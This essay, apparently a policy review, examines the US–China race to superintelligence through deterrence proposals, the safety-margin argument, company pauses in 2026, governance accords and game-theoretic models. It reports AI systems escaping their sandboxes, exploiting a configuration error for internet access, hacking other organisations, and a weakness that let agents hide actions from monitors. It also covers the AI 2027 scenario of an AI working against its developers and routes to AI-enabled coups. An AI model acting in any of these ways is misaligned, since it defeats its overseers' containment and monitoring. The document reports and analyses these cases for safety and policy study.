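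The trap has two further parts. Losing control of a system that could defeat great powers would be catastrophic, and progress fast enough to leave those powers behind would give researchers little time to learn to control it. If researchers did learn to control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that understood all this would prefer mutual restraint to racing, if each could trust the others to hold back.

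Their argument works only against someone who accepts that superintelligence would be decisive. Anyone who agrees with Fearon about nuclear deterrence has less reason to expect an attack, but also less reason to race. Even if superintelligence would be decisive, war would not necessarily follow, because China would have to attack a nuclear power over a system that did not exist yet. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that Chinese leaders might prefer to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal what they could and put it to better use.

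There is little evidence of how governments would behave. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were falling behind in AI regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players did not face the real consequences of war. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese officials' views show that they expect a gradual contest rather than an approaching moment of defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not do so, and China became a nuclear power in 1964.

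What leaders believe may matter more than what AI can do. Mueller argues that a government could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Participants in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. Those who considered falling behind China a greater threat than AI's danger to humanity were more inclined to recommend action against Chinese AI progress. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, concludes that a faster race might be safer, because it would shorten the period in which nobody knows how close the others are. This works only if states can see one another's progress, and a race gives them reasons to hide it. In the same volume, Brundage warns that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

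### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing would serve a state's own interests even if nobody attacked it. By racing, they mean making most decisions about AI with the goal of reaching AGI first. They argue that racing raises the risks, that the benefits of winning are doubtful, and that rivals may not race unless provoked.

They list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Three are familiar: loss of control, domination by whoever controls the AI, and war to stop a rival's project. The other two are a series of disruptions that brings down the institutions societies rely on, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI until people lose their influence.

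Teaching AI to do what its makers intend would address only the risk of losing control of it. The other risks call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time. Faster development also harms technical safety research, because doubling the pace halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And a test that finds a model dangerous helps little if the developer would lose too much by stopping.

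It is doubtful that a lead of months would become lasting dominance, because the necessary lead may be large and rivals can steal or sabotage the leading state's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if self-improving AI quickly opened a large gap, such fast progress would make loss of control more likely, and a state that loses control of its AI gains no strategic advantage from it.

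Advocates of racing can reply that if China races anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the United States does, so the United States had better win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes a Chinese race more likely. In 2025 they saw no true race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their model weights. Trump's talk of winning, at the UN in September 2026, could help change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the hardest case and the one that advocates of an American lead have in mind.

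### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (an AI entrepreneur) want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. This prospect is meant to deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the present, because they think AI powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone chose it.

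The threat of sabotage can deter only if each state knows roughly how far its rivals have got, what would provoke it, and how far the response might go. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend openness about data centres and clearly communicated "escalation ladders", meaning the order in which a state would move from milder to harsher measures. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

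Critics doubt that states could agree on what counts as going too far. Mazarr, who had earlier criticised MAIM with two RAND colleagues, sees no obvious threshold for attack in a technology that advances by small steps. He doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other in a state close to paranoia, he writes, and might strike by mistake. Mueller notes that a precise red line has a drawback too, because an opponent can safely go right up to it. Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw part of this. They call setting the thresholds a "wicked problem" that needs constant adjustment because it has no final technical solution, and they hope that clear signals will prevent misjudgments. This describes the difficulty fairly but leaves open when a government should act.

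Hidden projects are another problem for MAIM, because sabotage works best against a few huge data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such centres to become less necessary as algorithms and chips improve and training is spread over many sites, so MAIM could slow the most advanced projects for a while but not stop progress for good. MAIM also requires governments to share certain beliefs. A leader who doesn't think rivals fear superintelligence won't expect them to attack and won't be deterred.

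The critics worry most about escalation. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a range of measures that partly answers this worry, since a state can ruin one training run without destroying a whole industry. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, and AI may help defenders repair their software. If quiet sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government may be unable to stop a determined rival without measures that could start a war, and these may be too dangerous to threaten credibly.

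MAIM also requires states to leave their most valuable projects exposed. Mueller lists ways to protect an AI industry, including hiding sites, fortifying them and keeping spare capacity elsewhere, all of which would make sabotage harder. He mentions that a state could even place likely targets near civilians to make an attack seem more likely to escalate, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Mazarr thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to stand ready to do so.

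Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence would fail altogether because the first state to get AGI would win for good, so each side would rather launch an unsafe system than wait for the other. This conclusion depends on the assumption that victory would be permanent, which the evidence on diffusion and nuclear deterrence puts in doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more favourable to MAIM, which they think might allow more time for safety research, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed close. An open race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say whether it would be more dangerous than MAIM.

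### Surviving the transition whoever leads

RAND researchers have proposed strategies that do not depend on winning the race or threatening to stop it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The name recalls Cold War planning for nuclear forces that could "ride out" an attack and still retaliate, which left an enemy little to gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry resilient enough to keep working under attack, and would develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. They do not seek to limit the pace of AI progress.

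Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into preparing society for AI-related harm through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and disaster recovery plans. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) also puts resilience and risk management at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

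Much of this preparation would be useful whether AI advances suddenly or gradually, and a state can begin it without trusting anyone. But protection is expensive. Mueller warns that it must be paid for in advance, that it can slow AI development, and that an attacker will look for whatever remains unprotected. Resilient data centres would not help if American developers lost control of their own systems, and countermeasures would be of little use against a rival with a true strategic monopoly.

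Making data centres more resilient could also alarm a rival. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, learning that American data centres would soon be safe from sabotage would give them a reason to attack sooner. Mazarr's proposed promises of restraint are meant to reduce this fear, though he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The danger is smaller if both governments expect AI to advance unevenly and nuclear deterrence to survive, because neither would then see the other's lead as a threat to its existence.

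## Would a leading state use its lead to make AI safer?

A lead could give a state time to make its AI safer, even if the lead never becomes dominance. A state that is well ahead can slow down when its AI becomes dangerous, spend some months on testing and repairs, and still finish first. A state in a close race can't do this, because any pause would let its rival overtake it. Many people who want the United States to stay ahead rely on this safety-margin argument. A long lead does make it possible to be cautious without losing the race, but the argument doesn't establish that the leader would choose to be cautious.

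### How many months are there to spend?

Suppose the leading state is L months ahead. It loses T of those months if its rival steals or copies its work. It must also hold R months in reserve, because both sides keep secrets and it can't be sure how close the rival is. It can spend at most L − T − R months on safety.

ChinaTalk gives figures for the first two terms, drawing on the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. America's 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that by about half, to 6.5 months, which is close to the gap on benchmarks. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, bringing the lead to about nine months. If American intelligence could estimate China's progress only to within three months (an invented figure), six months would remain.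 Theft of the newest model's weights could reduce that to almost nothing.

A leading state could slow down without losing a month of its lead for every month of delay. If American companies finished their models on time but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have only older models to copy, and the true gap might even widen. The delay would allow more testing before release, but AI inside the companies would advance as fast as before. Limits on computing power would slow the research itself, but would also shorten the lead somewhat. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. By this rough estimate, halving American computing power would set American developers back by three months. Setting them back by a year would take a 13-fold cut, which would leave them with little more computing power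 than China has.

American companies could also widen the US lead by making their models harder to copy through distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other defences, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can learn a lot from both.

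People disagree about how much time safety requires. In September 2026 Amodei thought an extra year or two, spent on alignment (making AI pursue what its developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's essay, he said in November that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a 12-month lead would cover only the low end of what Amodei wants and a small part of what Lifland thinks necessary.

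Lifland concludes that safety probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing, although he doesn't expect that safety margin to be wide enough.

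The United States' lead over China is also different from any one company's lead. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are no more than a few months apart, so a company that stops for half a year may fall behind its American competitors while the country stays just as far ahead of China. To use the national lead for safety, all the leading American companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

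### A scenario with two endings

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Lifland and three others, has two versions, one in which the leader uses its lead to make AI safer and one in which it doesn't. It is fiction meant to make a forecast concrete, so it can illustrate the argument but can't show what would happen. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, is ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent, even though Chinese spies have stolen one of its models. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. With DeepCent about two months behind, a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

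In one ending of the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its lead and makes only superficial repairs to its AI, Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. People come to trust the successor and give it more and more control over the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 it kills humanity.

In the other ending, OpenBrain uses its lead to slow down and make its AI safer. It shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers, and trains new models whose reasoning people can read. To make up for the delay, the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, and humanity survives.

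The second ending works because the repair takes only months. If it took as long as Lifland expected in December 2026, DeepCent would finish first. This ending also leaves a small committee in charge of the world's most powerful AI, so the characters avoid losing control of AI by accepting a greater risk of domination.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic has put a version of the safety-margin argument into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models must have as they become more capable. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made a pause depend on whether Anthropic had a significant lead, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and careless ones overtake it. But when companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have such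 a lead, and competition is then a reason to continue with inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company halted frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also paused some training after the summer, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents there.

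These episodes show that a leading company can stop briefly and remain a leader. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it can't leave the race.

The slowdown by US companies is poor evidence that a lead produces caution, because it came only after the accidents, and the United States was already ahead of China before them. According to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents first broke into other organisations' computers.

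Anthropic's next step is better evidence of caution before an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' abilities to alignment and security, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

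Anthropic also began an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, so that people have time to study each model before it helps make its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

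Lifland has modelled how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining has much less effect in Lifland's model, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also measure only delay, so they leave out any benefit from the security work Anthropic's staff do in those six weeks.

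Other companies kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's restraint weakened its own position somewhat but did not slow American frontier AI development as a whole.

Amodei defends staying near the front as a way of making others safer. If a company's good practices attract staff and customers, competitors have a reason to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to set an example, even though Amodei admits that a company in second place can set one too. If the example is still not safe enough, setting it does not justify the extra speed.

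### What the government did

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a slowdown that one company can't bring about. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 models were capable enough to study, and two things had alarmed him. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had worked together that summer in an attack that hit Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

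His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help because some agreements among competitors to slow down are legally difficult.

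President Trump refused to slow the industry, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Before his September meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Only the federal government could make every American company slow down at once, so his refusal matters more than any company's pause. It also shows a gap in the safety-margin argument, because a president who thinks the danger is small and the prize is large has no reason to trade even a long lead for safety.

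China's reaction also matters, because the American lead shrinks if American policy makes China hurry. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This description had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep chip controls and preserve the American lead while slowing down.

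In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that if Chinese leaders believe the United States will use its lead to threaten Communist Party rule, they may cut corners on safety or concentrate their resources in one national company. If they believe it won't, they have more room to be careful. Brundage and Werner also think that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI. They therefore see the US lead as temporary, and think one of its best uses is to reassure China while there is still time to negotiate.

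### Who controls the AI inside the leading state?

The claim that the leading state will use its AI well is partly a claim about its own institutions. In the United States a few companies train and run the most capable systems, and the government's main statement of what they owe the public is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to:

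- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

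The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and executives from Palantir, which supplies software to governments, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of the four layers requires a company to slow down, and none limits what a company's owners or the government may do with a system that works perfectly. Amodei called the accord "a start". Trump also said he was considering a 10-member committee on AI safety, but he didn't name any members.

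External review can find problems that a company has missed. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards. As of October, METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, and the accord does not require companies to allow such checks.

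In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving such decisions to the industry, and particularly to Amodei, whose company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's November proposals would give the government more power, including the power to block the training or release of models that present an unacceptable risk. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also argued that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Lifland accepts that officials would make disputed judgements, but trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own profits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to take the choice away from both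 companies and officials with a law banning AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

A more serious danger is that a small group could use advanced AI to take over the leading state itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and experts, who can refuse. AI that can do their work would remove that check. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI openly loyal to him. Someone inside a company could train a secret loyalty into AI that the government and the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and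 designing weapons.

The third route directly conflicts with the safety-margin argument. A project with a longer lead has more time for safety work, but fewer people outside it have AI that could resist its owners. Competition between companies limits each one's power but also pushes them to hurry. Merging them, as the government partly does in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, would make it easier to slow down but also easier for a few people to take control. Davidson and his colleagues propose reducing this danger by giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, auditing AI for secret loyalties, and training it to refuse to help with a coup.

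Defenders of American leadership reply that it still matters which country leads. In a democracy, courts can overrule the executive, voters can remove it, legislators can propose a ban that the president opposes, and newspapers can reveal that a company ignored warnings. China's one-party system has much weaker versions of these checks, or none. Even a flawed democracy may therefore be less likely than a dictatorship to let one group control AI permanently.

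That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to want any state far ahead of all the others. Legislation is slow, and Amodei himself worries that AI is moving faster than lawmakers can. The Justice Department, Trump's chosen guardrail, can prosecute companies and criminals but is poorly placed to restrain the president, because it answers to him. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks why the United States should expect to keep control of AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Courts and elections work by restraining people, so they would help little against a system that no longer obeyed anyone.

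## What do formal models say about racing and restraint?

Whether the United States or China should slow down depends partly on how the other would respond. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. A modeller lists each player's choices, assigns each player a number, called a payoff, for every outcome, and looks for stable outcomes, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Because the payoffs are assumptions, the models can't be used to predict what either government will do, but modellers can use them to work out which beliefs about AI would make racing or restraint the sensible choice.

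### Two dilemmas

Suppose the United States and China each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. The payoffs below are invented, with the American payoff first.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
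| **United States races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 7 by racing and 6 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

A trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, has different payoffs. The second name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each settles for a hare if they doubt the others will cooperate.

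| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

In this game, the United States does best by being careful if China is careful, and by racing if China races. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable. Neither country wants to cheat, so each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence is not enough, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

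The two tables differ only in the size of the danger that racing creates for both countries, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the trust dilemma. AI is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma if coming first brings lasting dominance and if cutting corners greatly improves a country's chance of coming first. It is more likely to be a trust dilemma if racing could easily end in loss of control, or if nuclear weapons and slow adoption would leave the winner with only a modest advantage.

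Critics of a ban on superintelligence usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Like Katzke and Futerman before them, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this assumption. One objection they cite comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Its commentary pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion pursuing superintelligence, and concluded that a unilateral moratorium would hand "an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but pausing alone is a mistake in both payoff tables, so the objection doesn't show that either country would break a moratorium the other was keeping.

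### What rivals know about each other

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses once how safe to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity (e) measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

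If every team knows every team's capability, the leader can keep its lead with a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its capability gap over the next team and e is the enmity between teams. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up could win by being less safe, and would prefer that risk to losing. With a gap of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.4. The formula expresses the safety-margin argument and shows that how cautious a lead allows a team to be depends on how hostile its rivals are.

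Adding teams can also raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, so can knowing more about the teams' capabilities. In one case, two total enemies each have a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If both know both capabilities, the average risk of disaster is about 42%. Teams that know the race is close cut safety to win, but teams that know nothing have less reason to, since a small cut will seldom decide a race in which the gap could be as large as 2.

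The weakest assumption in Armstrong and his colleagues' model is that a disaster is never worse than losing to a total enemy. A government that thought human extinction was far worse than a rival's supremacy would be more careful than any team in the model.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revisit the effect of information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states race to use a powerful and dangerous military technology, and each trades safety against performance. Each state's capability may be unknown to everyone, known only to that state, or public. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Revealing capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, because states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close have more reason to sacrifice safety.

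On this account, evidence that China is eight months behind might slow the race, and evidence of parity might speed it up. False reports of parity, such as the one Axios ran about Kimi K3, are therefore dangerous. The main weakness of this approach is that it takes what states know as given, when real governments can hide or exaggerate their progress.

### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

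Whether fear of a worse disaster makes countries race less depends on whether one country's restraint makes that disaster less likely.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the formulas behind the two payoff tables above. Two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. Both lose c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first.

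Accelerating against a careful rival therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected reward. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and in a trust dilemma if c is larger. The tables above use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the gain is 2.

Raising c can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but mutual racing stays stable in this model however large c becomes. A country that holds back while its rival races still suffers the full harm c, so it has no reason to hold back. The model's weakest assumption is that one country's restraint does nothing to reduce this harm if the other races. The careful country might still come first and build a safe AI, and two countries racing may be more dangerous than one.

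Abraham and colleagues then let the game continue for many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. If each country must keep the same pace throughout, restraint is stable only when the extra income per round from careful development exceeds the net gain from racing multiplied by the odds of AGI arriving in that round (the chance that it arrives divided by the chance that it doesn't). In the prisoner's dilemma above, the net gain is 2 − 1 = 1, so careful development has to earn over 0.11 more than racing if the chance of AGI is 10% per round, and over 1 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, and it may already be hard, because nothing guarantees that the more careful country earns more from its AI.

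Countries that can respond to each other's actions have another way to avoid a race. Each can stay careful as long as the other does, and threaten to race permanently after any breach. This can work if AGI still seems far off and both countries do better when both are careful than when both race. Each must also be able to detect a breach, so the threat depends on verification.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two countries decide when to launch AGI. The first to launch pays a cost I. With probability π its AI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. The two payoffs are:

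- launching first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival launch: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country launches whenever the prize exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

If π is 0.8, D is 100, I is 10 and S is zero, a country will launch first for any prize above 12.5, even though the launch is worth its expected cost only if the prize exceeds 37.5. With a prize of 20, the expected value is −14 for launching first and −20 for letting the rival launch. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises to 262.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more launches irrational for the world but doesn't prevent any of them.

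Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a nuclear first strike survives, so more destructive weapons make it more reluctant to strike, but holding back from launching AGI doesn't protect a country if its rival launches instead. This argument depends on someone launching now whatever this country does, and on the chance of disaster being the same whoever launches. If one country's restraint led the other to wait too, the risk of catastrophe would again be a reason to hold back.

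Tan argues that Abraham and colleagues model countries that can still choose whether to race, while he models the end of a race already under way. If he is right, both models can be correct, and an agreement has a better chance early than late. Tan also claims that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they leave the prize unchanged. OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke out of their test environments are some evidence against this, but the pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI was not about to lose a race for final victory.

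Tan's model also covers countries that think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 100, launching first appears to avoid an expected loss of 10, which justifies launching even if the prize is zero. The people who worry most about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who heads xAI. If one of them is right about being safer, that developer's lead would reduce the danger. But if each believes it is safer, all of them hurry and none has time to be as safe as it planned.

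Sharing the prize makes losing less bad. With the numbers above, Tan's formulas imply that guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would stop either country from launching before it was good for both. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a similar idea to companies, using Armstrong and his colleagues' model. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI with other countries might have some of this effect if rivals believed it. Tan also considers making the launcher liable for damage, but concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe. Monitoring would ease the pressure early in a race by showing each country that the other was far from finishing, but it could do harm near the end, because a country that saw its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system first.

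### When would both sides pause?

Roussel and colleagues assume, unlike Tan, that a country can reduce the danger by holding back even if its rival races. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If a pausing state wins anyway, its superintelligence is safe. If a racing state wins, there is some chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Five numbers determine what each state should do:

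- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If W is 1 and C is 2, moving from defeat to catastrophe is twice as bad as moving from defeat to victory is good.
- s is the safety of a racing state. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, a 15% chance of catastrophe, which they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.
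- Δ is the capability gap between leader and laggard.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, a slight advantage almost guarantees victory.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost in capability equal to 1 − s, or 0.15. Dividing the boost by the uncertainty gives B = (1 − s)/σ. Each state then pauses if C is at least as high as a threshold:

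| State | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 |

If W = 1, σ = 0.2 and there is no gap, P is one half and B is 0.75. When C is below 0.76, each state races whatever its rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 0.76 and 2.16, each state does what its rival does, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the two are in a trust dilemma. When C is above 2.16, each state pauses whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

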